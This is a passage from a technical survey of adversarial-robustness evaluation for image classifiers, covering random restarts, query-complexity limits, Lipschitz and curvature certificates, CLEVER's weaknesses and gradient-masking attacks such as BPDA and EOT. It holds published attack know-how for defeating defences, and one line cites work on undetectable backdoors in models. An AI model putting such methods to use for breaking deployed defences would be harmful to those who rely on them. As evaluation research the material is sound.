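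- an estimated total number of optima of w(N − 1)/(N − w − 2), and
- a chance of w(w + 1)/(N(N − 1)) that the next search finds a new one.

Only N and w enter the formulas. How often the searches reached each optimum makes no difference.

Their simplest rule is to stop when the estimated total, rounded to a whole number, equals w. More elaborate rules assign a penalty to each further search and each missed optimum, and stop when the expected penalty for continuing exceeds the expected benefit. Boender and Rinnooy Kan say that no such method can guarantee it has found the best optimum when the number of optima is unknown.

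On the running example, the simple rule would normally stop after 16 restarts, once the restarts had reached both ends of the interval. An evaluator who continued to 100 restarts and still had only two maxima would estimate a total of 2.06 maxima and a 94% probability that no others exist. The estimated chance of finding a new maximum on the next run would be 0.0006, close to the true 0.001. But these estimates don't measure the height of a missing maximum, which here is four times that of the others.

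Lagaris and Tsoulos tested the simple rule on functions with a known number of minima, averaging over 100 runs. On one four-dimensional function with 100 minima, the rule stopped after finding 12. On a two-dimensional function with 400 minima, it found them all but used 8 million function evaluations, where one of their own rules needed about 210,000. The rule probably stopped early on the first function because most of the first searches ended in a few large basins, so no new minima seemed to be left.

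One of the rules that Lagaris and Tsoulos propose tracks a statistic that shrinks as the search continues, and ends the search once the statistic has fallen to half its value when the last new minimum was found. That rule found 95 of the 100 minima on the four-dimensional function, but it needed about 1,100 times as many function evaluations. Images have far more than four dimensions, so listing all the maxima of an image network's loss is unrealistic.

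When nearly every restart finds a new maximum, the estimates become extreme. With 97 different maxima in 100 restarts, the estimated total is 9,603, and the next restart has a 96% chance of finding a new one. With 98 or more, the formula for the total gives no estimate.

The data of Mądry and colleagues may be of this kind. They give no count of distinct maxima, but if the typical pair lay as far apart as two random points, it is reasonable to infer that most of the 100,000 runs ended at different maxima. Most basins would then still be unseen, however close together the losses were. (The inference fails to the extent that the end points differed only in pixels the network ignores.)

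This is compatible with the 95% limit. After 100,000 restarts, the starting points that lead above the best loss found make up at most about 0.003% of the ball, but that region could still contain any number of small basins. Boender and Rinnooy Kan suggest that, without other information, the chance of having missed the best optimum equals the share of optima not yet found. By that standard, the 100,000 runs almost certainly missed the highest maximum. The narrow clusters make it plausible that the highest maximum is only trivially above the best loss found, but the restarts cannot establish this.

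### Cases in which restarts changed the result

Restarts change published results even on networks whose final losses agree closely across runs. On the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 20 restarts of the 40-step attack fooled the network on 28 more images per thousand than a single run did. One possible explanation is that, on some images, the loss at which the prediction flips lies within the narrow range of final losses, so a small difference between runs decides whether the attack succeeds.

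Running an attack for more steps does not show how much restarts would lower accuracy. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 57.4% under a 20-step attack and 57.2% under a 100-step attack, so the attack seemed to have converged. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 test images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%.

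A sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The main claim of Hendrycks and colleagues still held, because their network scored 7.1 points above an adversarially trained network without pre-training, even though that second network was tested only against the weaker attack.

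Logit pairing did much worse. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed training a network to give similar class scores, or logits, to an image and its attacked version. The paper reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) attacked the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. It used the same perturbation size, 16/255, and the same kind of targeted attack, which tries to make the network output a particular wrong class. Raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time.

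The decisive change was the number of steps. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss surface around some images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, and that the attack needed more steps to converge but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said in private correspondence that their published figures came from different, unreleased models. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released model isn't robust, but the original 27.9% figure remains untested.

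*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) studied a wider family of these methods and separated the effect of restarts from the effects of other settings. Clean logit pairing (CLP) pairs only unattacked images, and logit squeezing (LSQ) penalizes large logits. Both take much less compute than adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under three attacks on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3, with step sizes on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

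| Training method | 40 steps of 0.01, 1 restart | 200 steps of 0.2, 1 restart | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Taking more and larger steps removed about half of the apparent robustness of the two low-compute methods, and restarts removed most of the rest. For the CLP network, Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of all 10,000 restarts on individual images. On some images, only a run with a good starting point reached a high loss. Whether restarts agree closely therefore depends on the network and the image, so evaluators cannot assume agreement for a new defence.

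Restarts also reversed the ranking of two training methods. Under the default attack, adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy by 1.4 points. After 10,000 restarts, the network with pairing was 2.3 points less accurate. Neither difference is large for a sample of 1,000 images, but anyone who compared the methods using one default run would have picked the one that did worse under the stronger attack.

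On CIFAR-10, restarts mattered less. Larger and more numerous steps cut the accuracy of the LSQ network from 27.0% to 7.0%, and 100 restarts cut it further to 1.7%. For an adversarially trained network, 100 restarts lowered accuracy only from 7.6% to 6.7%. (These figures are low because Mosbach and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255, twice the usual size for CIFAR-10.)

### Choosing and reporting a number of restarts

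Either steps or restarts can be the bottleneck, so it makes sense to tune a single run before adding restarts. Ten thousand restarts of a badly tuned attack can waste a lot of computing time. Mosbach and colleagues recommend an exhaustive search over step sizes and numbers of steps, together with many restarts.

The number of restarts, N, then depends on the smallest hit chance that the evaluator wants to detect. N has to be about 3 divided by that hit chance to give a 95% chance of at least one success on a given image. Detecting a hit chance of 1% takes 300 restarts, and 0.1% takes 3,000. With 100 steps each, 3,000 restarts on 1,000 images require 300 million gradient computations, which takes little compute for a small MNIST network and a great deal for a large network.

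The limit of 3/N applies to a single image. In a test set, some surviving images will probably have a higher hit chance. To cover M surviving images at once with 95% confidence, the limit must be ln(20M)/N. For 1,000 images this is about 10/N, so the evaluator needs roughly three times as many restarts to get the same limit.

An evaluator can use a pilot run to judge whether more restarts are worth the compute. The Good–Turing argument works for broken images as well as for maxima. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 restarts on every image and finds that 12 images were each broken by exactly one restart. The next restart should then break about 12/100, or 0.12, more images, and another 100 restarts should break at most about 12. To get these counts, the evaluator has to keep attacking images that are already broken. Many evaluators drop those images to save time, but they can still record accuracy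 after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 restarts and check whether it is still falling.

A report of the result should give the number of restarts and steps, the step size, the loss function, the distribution of starting points and the number of images. It should also state that an image counts as broken if any restart broke it. Under that rule, adding restarts can lower accuracy but never raise it, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both were attacked with the same number of restarts. For the images that survive, the evaluator can report that none of N runs of this attack succeeded and give the upper limit on its success rate per run.

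### Blind spots that all restarts share

That limit applies only to the attack that produced it. Restarts change the starting point but not the loss function, the step rule or the source of the gradients. If one of these prevents the attack from reaching a maximum, it does so on every run. In the running example, no PGD run with steps of 0.01 settles on the spike, wherever it starts. If the gradient is zero everywhere, a signed step doesn't move the input, so a thousand restarts only test a thousand random points.

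The interval attack described earlier exposed such a blind spot in a trained network. PGD failed on all 100,000 restarts on the two MNIST images that the interval attack broke from most of its starts, which puts a PGD restart's chance of success on those images below 0.003%.

An attack that uses no gradients can also do better than PGD. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) attacked adversarially trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.4. The average error was 10.86% under 100-step PGD, 15.18% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 19.58% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. Square Attack's higher error is a warning sign of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attack although adversarial inputs exist.

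Liu and colleagues did not vary the number of restarts, so more restarts might have closed part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, PGD produced more errors than Square Attack (54.97% against 50.59% for one type of network). An evaluator cannot know in advance which attack will do better on a new model. Once the restart curve has flattened, the remaining computing time is better spent on an attack that works differently.

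## Why gradients alone cannot bound the maximum, and which added facts can

No number of queries can by itself prove an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whichever attack chooses them. In the running example, L and L₀ have the same values and slopes everywhere outside the spike between δ = 0.099 and δ = 0.101, so queries outside the spike return the same results for both.

Suppose an evaluator has a fixed rule, however elaborate, for choosing queries and reaching a verdict. Each query can depend on all the earlier answers. The evaluator runs the rule on L₀, and no query falls on the stretch where L has its spike. If the evaluator then runs the same rule on L, the first query is the same because it doesn't depend on any answers, so the first answer is the same too. The second query depends only on the first answer, so it is also the same, and so on through the verdict.

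The rule therefore gives the same result for both functions. A stated maximum of 1.55 is correct for L₀ but wrong for L, whose maximum is 6. An upper bound of 6 holds for both, but the query results don't justify choosing 6 over 60, since a taller spike would have produced the same results.

A query that lands on this spike exposes it, but the spike could have been somewhere else. After 100 queries, at least one unqueried stretch of the interval has length 0.0198 or more, enough room for nine such spikes. A network with five ReLUs can put a spike there (two for L₀ and three for the spike), so knowing that the network is tiny doesn't help without also knowing its weights.

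Choosing queries at random doesn't solve the problem either. If we divide the interval into 1,000 cells, each as wide as the spike, an attack that makes 100 queries on L₀ visits at most 100 of them, so there must be a cell that it visits in no more than 10% of runs. If the spike is in that cell, at least 90% of runs look exactly like runs on L₀.

### Oracle complexity

Optimization theory has a general form of this argument. In the standard model, which *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026) credits to Nemirovsky and Yudin's 1983 work, a method queries an "oracle" at a series of points and receives the function's value and gradient at each. The only thing known about the function in advance is that it belongs to some class, such as the convex functions. A lower bound of N queries means that every deterministic method that makes fewer than N fails on at least one function in the class.

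The argument requires only that the oracle be local. Nemirovski's lecture notes, *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming* (1994), call an oracle local if its answer at a point depends only on how the function behaves in a neighbourhood of that point. Loss values, gradients and second derivatives are all local, so a second-order attack cannot distinguish L from L₀ either. The network's weights are not local information.

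Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, describes the proof technique as a "resisting oracle". The oracle starts without a fixed function. Its answers only have to be consistent with some function in the class, and the analyst constructs the bad function after the method has stopped.

The number of queries needed depends on which functions the class rules out. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2020) consider functions of one variable whose values lie between 0 and 1 and which have a minimum at some point between 0 and 1. If nothing else is known about the function, no finite number of value queries is enough to get within 1/2 of the minimum.

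For convex functions of one variable, Nemirovski shows that bisection gets within τ of the minimum in about log₂(V/τ) queries, where V is the known range of values. With V = 8 and τ = 0.01, it takes ten queries. Once a convex function starts to rise, it cannot fall again, so each gradient rules out half of the remaining interval. An attacker maximizes the loss instead, so the corresponding case is a concave loss, for which the stationary condition c(δ) gives an upper bound. A gradient limits the loss at distant points only when combined with a fact that holds across the whole perturbation set, such as concavity.

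### What the argument does not show

None of this means that PGD's answer is wrong. It is right on L₀, and the queries merely fail to prove it.

The bad functions are also artificial, because the analyst designs each one to defeat a particular method. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) describes "benign nonconvexity" in many problems, especially in machine learning, where algorithms usually find the global minimum easily although the general problem is intractable. The tight clusters of PGD losses that Mądry and colleagues found may be similar. But an evaluator who relies on benign nonconvexity is making an empirical assumption about the network, and that assumption is riskier for networks trained to withstand PGD.

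Finally, the network is a black box in this argument, but an evaluator usually has its weights. The weights of a large network are much harder to interpret than those of L, but an evaluator can use them to derive facts that hold over the whole perturbation set. The two most useful are limits on how steep the loss can be and how sharply it can curve.

### A known limit on the slope

A function is Lipschitz with constant K in the ℓ∞ norm if its values at two points never differ by more than K times the largest difference in any single pixel. For a loss with gradients, K is the largest value of ‖∇L‖₁ anywhere in the perturbation set. FGSM predicts a rise of ε‖∇L‖₁ from the gradient at the original input, and the Lipschitz bound puts the steepest gradient in its place:

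L(δ) ≤ L(0) + Kε for every δ in S.

For L₀, K is 0.5 and the loss at δ = 0 is 1.05, so one query proves an upper bound of 1.55. An attack reaches that loss at δ = −1, so 1.55 is the maximum. For L, K is 4,999.5 because of the spike, so the same query proves only that the loss is at most 5,000.55, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

More queries tighten the bound. The evaluator can divide the ball into equal boxes and query the centre of each. If every box extends τ/K from its centre in each direction, the loss anywhere in a box is at most τ above the loss at its centre, so the highest queried loss is within τ of the maximum. The ball is 2ε wide and each box is 2τ/K wide, so the grid needs about

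(Kε/τ)^d queries.

For L and a tolerance of 1, that is about 5,000 queries, which are easy to run. In many dimensions, the exponent makes the grid need too many queries to run. When Kε/τ = 1, the grid is a single query at the centre and the tolerance is Kε. Halving that tolerance raises Kε/τ to 2, and for an MNIST image, with d = 784, the grid then needs 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, queries.

No choice of queries can avoid this in the worst case. *Topics in Convex Optimisation* (Fawzi, 2019) proves this for minimization, and the same argument works for an attack. Suppose the method runs on a loss that is zero everywhere, and the ball is divided into more boxes than there are queries. Some box then contains no query. If the loss is changed to have a bump in that box, rising from its edge as steeply as K allows, the method gets the same answers as before and misses the bump.

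Nesterov's version of the lower bound is (Kε/τ)^d queries when rescaled from a cube with sides of length 1 to a ball with sides of length 2ε. The grid achieves this count, so Nesterov calls the grid worst-case optimal. Both lecturers state their bounds for methods that query only values, but gradients would not help, because the bump doesn't change the loss near any query outside its box.

The tolerance is also unavoidable. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) constructs Lipschitz functions of one variable for which no algorithm is guaranteed to find the exact minimum in finite time, even if it only has to succeed with a fixed positive probability.

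Recent work shows that much more modest goals can require just as many queries. In *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, Ding and Yuan (2026) study Lipschitz functions that may have kinks, as the loss of a ReLU network does. Their goal is only to find an approximate Goldstein stationary point, where some weighted average of the nearby gradients is close to zero. At fixed and sufficiently fine accuracy, any deterministic method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. At coarser accuracy, they give a first-order method whose query count doesn't depend on the dimension.

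*Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* (2026) proves a similar exponential bound when the search is confined to certain products of convex sets. An ℓ∞ ball is a product of intervals. Neither result covers PGD from random starts, because both concern deterministic methods.

An evaluator also needs a way to calculate K. Multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path through the network and summing the products gives a valid K, but often a loose one. For L, the sum is 20,000, four times the true constant, and in deep networks the overestimate multiplies from layer to layer.

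### A known limit on the curvature

Suppose instead that the second derivative of the loss along any direction never exceeds M. The loss can then rise above its tangent at the original input by at most M‖δ‖₂²/2. In an ℓ∞ ball the squared length ‖δ‖₂² is at most dε², and the tangent itself rises by at most ε‖∇L(0)‖₁, the FGSM prediction. Adding these up gives

max L ≤ L(0) + ε‖∇L(0)‖₁ + Mdε²/2.

This is an upper bound from one loss value and one gradient. Take L(0) = 0.1, ‖∇L(0)‖₁ = 2, ε = 0.1, M = 0.5 and d = 784. The bound is

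0.1 + 0.2 + 1.96 = 2.26.

The curvature term contributes almost all of the 2.26 bound, because it allows the loss to curve upwards at the maximum rate in every direction at once. The bound is well above ln 2, or 0.693, so it doesn't rule out a wrong prediction. If M were 0.1, the bound would be 0.692, and the evaluator would have a certificate. Halving ε to 0.05 instead would give nearly the same bound, 0.69.

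A curvature limit restricts how much a function can rise between queried points. A smooth spike as narrow and tall as the one in L would need a second derivative of about 20 million, so any realistic M excludes it. But many wide, low bumps remain possible in high dimensions. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) notes that the number of queries needed to get close to the optimum of a smooth non-convex function still grows exponentially with d.

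ReLU networks have no such M, because their slope jumps at every kink. Estimating M by sampling would be misleading here, because the second derivative of L is zero wherever it exists. An evaluator who put M = 0 into the formula would get 1.05 + 0.5 = 1.55 and miss the spike.

*Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) computes curvature bounds from the weights of networks with smooth units. In a two-layer network, the second derivatives depend on the input only through the curvature of each hidden unit. A sigmoid's curvature is bounded, so substituting its extreme values gives a bound on the network's curvature that holds for every input. For deeper networks, the method multiplies the norms of the layers, and the bound gets looser with depth.

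Singla and Feizi then use the curvature limit to turn a local search into a proof. Let f be the true class's lead over one wrong class, and let m be a negative number such that the second derivative of f never falls below it. Minimizing f over an ℓ2 ball of radius ρ is a non-convex problem. They minimize

f(x + δ) + (η/2)(‖δ‖₂² − ρ²)

instead, with no restriction on δ. If η is at least −m, the second term curves upwards enough to cancel any downward curvature in f, so the sum is convex and gradient descent can find its minimum. Inside the ball the second term is never positive, so this minimum is a proved lower bound on f there. If the minimizing δ also has length exactly ρ, the bound is exact and δ is the worst allowed perturbation.

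The results depend on how the network was trained. The table shows certified accuracy for sigmoid networks on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

| Layers | Ordinary training | With a penalty on curvature | With the penalty and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.17% | 83.53% | 95.59% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 88.33% | 94.99% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 89.61% | 93.41% |

With somewhat stronger penalties, the method found the provably worst perturbation for every image, but these penalties lowered the four-layer network's ordinary accuracy by about three points. Without a penalty, the method found the worst perturbation for 5% of images on the two-layer network and for none on the deeper ones.

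The zeros in the table reflect loose curvature bounds and don't necessarily mean the networks are fragile. On the ordinary four-layer network, the curvature method certified an average radius of 0.005, while CROWN, a verifier that bounds slopes instead, certified 0.195. The ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is also small by the standards of ℓ∞ evaluations, since the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside an ℓ2 ball of that radius around an MNIST image has an ε of only 0.018.

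Singla and Feizi say that their technique doesn't apply to ReLU networks in general, though they give a variant for those with two layers. Curvature is therefore little help in evaluating a ReLU network that someone else has already trained. To use it, an evaluator has to influence the choice of architecture and training.

### CLEVER and the problem of estimating a bound

When the weights give only a loose K, one option is to estimate K from sampled gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses this approach to compute a robustness score called CLEVER, which estimates how far an input can move before the prediction could change. If the true class leads a wrong class by a margin g, and the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance, then no perturbation smaller than g/K can close the lead, so g/K is a certificate when K is the true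 value.

To estimate K, Weng and colleagues sample 1,024 random points in a ball around the input, compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each, and keep the largest, repeating this 500 times. Even the largest sampled norm is probably below the true maximum, so they extrapolate using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues fit one of these, the reverse Weibull family, to the 500 maxima. Its distributions have a finite upper endpoint, and they use the fitted endpoint as K.

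For nearly all images, a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the reverse Weibull family. However, the test compares the fitted curve only with the sampled maxima, so it cannot check the end of the curve, which lies beyond them.

The paper's own results include scores that were too high. A lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example cannot exceed the distance of one that an attack has found, so the score is not a valid bound for any image where it does. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the score exceeded the ℓ2 distance of an attack's adversarial example for between 15% and 25% of images, depending on the target class. On two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues say the excess was fairly small, and none of the scores for ℓ∞ distance had this problem.

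Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER's error can be arbitrarily large. His example puts a staircase function, which rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels, in front of any fragile network. The rounding barely changes the network's predictions, so the network stays fragile. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER treats the network as constant.

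A staircase has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps to make the function Lipschitz. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that any sample lands on one falls towards zero. CLEVER can fail in the same way on the running example. Its 512,000 samples would almost certainly hit the spike in L, but they would miss a spike of the same height and a thousandth of the width about 60% of the time. When they missed it, every sampled slope would have size 0.5, and K would seem to be 0.5.

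Goodfellow also pointed out that computer rounding can flatten gradients even when no one intends it, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. He concluded that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know their network's layers. A designer who has added a staircase can run the network with it and then compute gradients as if it were not there, since its output is close to its input. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network. For the easiest target class, the added layers no longer inflated the average score, which was 0.142 without any added layer, 0.102 with coarser rounding of colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

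The reply deals with masking that the evaluator knows about and can remove. Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. The reply doesn't deal with steep ramps that training produced in the weights, where there is no separate layer to bypass. Weng and colleagues also proposed a second-order score, but it estimates the maximum curvature by sampling and so has the same weakness.

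Goodfellow is right on the central point. The CLEVER score depends on gradients at sampled points, so the indistinguishability argument applies to it as it does to PGD. An evaluator may find the score useful for locating where a stronger attack could succeed, but cannot use it as the upper bound on the loss when computing the gap.

### What the weights can settle, and at what cost

Given a ReLU network's weights, a program can determine whether some perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball makes a wrong class score at least as high as the true one. This is a case of a more general problem, which is to decide whether any input to a given network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete.

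The problem belongs to the class NP because a "yes" answer is easy to check: one runs the proposed input through the network. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A single ReLU then evaluates a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

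y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

For each clause, the network computes a value y, which is 1 if at least one term in the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, and the sum equals the number of clauses only if the inputs satisfy all of them. A method that could always decide whether any input makes the network reach that sum could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem.

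The construction also has to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, because setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy every clause. The paper's constraint doesn't ensure this, since it also allows 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be at most some small number fixes this, and the rest of the proof then works.

The result limits attacks as well as verifiers. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an adversarial example whenever one exists, even with full access to the weights. The query bounds need no unproved assumption, but they apply only to methods that ignore the weights.

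It also explains why certifying a network is so much harder than attacking it. An adversarial example is a short proof that a network is not robust, and anyone can check it by running the network once. A robust network may have no short proof of its robustness. If every robust network had one that could be checked in polynomial time, NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can have adversarial inputs that no efficient observer will find, in some cases even with full access to the weights.

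Like the query bounds, NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and particular networks can be much easier. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to check. The running example has four ReLUs and therefore 16 possible combinations, but only four of those combinations occur on the interval.

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of ReLU states would be impossible, but the verifier proved several safety properties of these networks because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. But the networks have only five inputs, so the results are weak evidence of how long the same search would take on an image network.

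## Checking for misleading gradients and trying other attacks

A complete search over the ReLUs would take too long on most image networks, so evaluators still depend on gradient attacks. When such an attack fails on an image, either the network is robust there or the attack has missed an adversarial example. An attack can miss one because of gradient masking, which often has a specific cause that an evaluator can find and remove.

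In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference relied on masked gradients. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a certificate. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, using only the perturbations that each defence's own paper allowed.

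Those seven defences masked gradients by design, but undefended networks can also have masked gradients, and the cause is often the loss function.

### A loss too close to zero

To compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, backpropagation starts with each class's probability, minus 1 for the true class. It then multiplies these values by the slopes of the class scores. If the network is correct and almost certain, the starting values are all tiny. In exact arithmetic this would not matter to PGD, which uses only the sign of each component of the gradient. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this corrupts the gradient.

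Gradients can be misleading because of underflow, which turns a very small number into zero. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this problem in networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. For one image, the two class scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class should have had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer returned zero, so the whole gradient was zero and PGD had no direction to follow. On a similar-looking image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the wrong class had a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was nonzero.

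The other problem is rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ rounds to 1, so the difference for the true class can become zero while the difference for its rival does not. The attack then tries to raise the rival's score without also trying to lower the true class's score, which may be the wrong direction. With two classes, this begins when the true class's score is about 17 higher than its rival's.

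A large gap between the top score and the others does not make a network robust. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every score ten times larger but changes no predictions. Robust accuracy therefore stays the same, while the loss on correctly classified images moves much closer to zero.

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, avoid vanishing gradients by changing the label in the loss. They perturb the image to lower the cross-entropy for the second most likely class. This loss is large exactly when the network assigns the true class a probability near 1, so its gradient does not vanish. Any misclassification still counts as a success.

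They tried this on images that ordinary attacks had failed to break, and gave the ordinary attacks the same number of random starts to keep the comparison fair. On a small CIFAR-10 network with no defence, at ε = 4/255, the new loss cut accuracy from 28.7% to 9.9% under FGSM and from 6.3% to 0.1% under PGD.

Either PGD figure shows that the network is fragile, but the error matters more when comparing networks. Under one PGD attack, a network 16 times as wide as another seemed about 10 percentage points more robust. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for vanishing loss and for kinks in the network, the difference fell to 0.4 points. Most of the apparent advantage had come from the wider network's gradients being less useful to the attack. An adversarially trained network lost less than one point under the corrected attack, so its robustness did not come from this effect.

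Yu and colleagues keep the original label and rescale the scores instead. At each step they multiply all the scores by t/Δ, where Δ is the current gap between the two highest scores. This makes the gap equal to t, whatever the size of the weights. They treat Δ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the rescaling doesn't add a term to the gradient.

A large t makes the probabilities extreme again, while a small t shrinks the gradient through the factor t/Δ. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which is largest at t ≈ 1.28. An earlier version of the method used t = 1, which gives 97% of that maximum, so choosing the optimal t makes little difference here. Yu and colleagues report that their version produces stronger attacks than cross-entropy and three other losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

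A third remedy uses scores instead of probabilities. Mahmood and colleagues maximize the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, which Robey and colleagues also recommend for other reasons. This difference contains no exponentials, so it cannot underflow when the true class has a large lead. Lee and Chandrakasan had reported masking in several networks without a defence five years before Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to observe it in such networks.

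### Components that break or randomize the gradient

Some defences pass the input through an operation with no useful gradient before it reaches the network. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow's staircase function made CLEVER's results misleading for the same reason.

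Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forwards, including the encoding, so the loss is correct. When it computes the gradient, it replaces the encoding's steps with ramps, which have a slope. If an operation returns an image close to its input, as JPEG compression does, the attack can compute the gradient as if the operation did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. Using the approximation in the forward pass as well worked far worse, because the attack then optimized against a different network.

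The designers of thermometer encoding had combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the designers had trained the network against their own, weaker attack.

Ordinary networks have a mild form of the same problem. A ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back, but a perturbation can switch it on. Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs in a small network. It also changed which input was largest, and therefore passed on, in 20.6% of the max-pooling units. Replacing both with smooth functions in the gradient calculation usually changed accuracy under PGD by less than one point. Accuracy under FGSM changed by as much as 10 points on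 one network, because a single long step crosses more kinks.

Defences that use randomness need a different remedy. One of the seven resizes each image by a random amount and adds a random border before classifying it. A gradient computed for one resizing may be useless for the next. The designers had attacked a small, fixed set of resizings, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible.

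Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which draws new random resizings at every step and averages their gradients. This works because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. Against another defence, which randomly drops some of the network's units, averaging ten gradients per step was enough.

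Two more defences used a generative model, which produces realistic images, to clean each input before classification. Cleaning takes many repeated computations, and the gradient through all of them tends to shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. The table lists all seven defences.

| Defence | What it does | What Athalye and colleagues used | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | BPDA | 0% |
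| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs by their distance from neighbours | high-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | randomly drops units of the network | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and border at random | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | replaces the image with a more probable one nearby | BPDA | 9% |
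| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with one that a generator can produce | BPDA | 55% |

The figures come from different datasets and perturbation sets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Versions of thermometer encoding and PixelDefend that included adversarial training kept more accuracy, but neither did better than adversarial training alone.

### Attacks that stop too early

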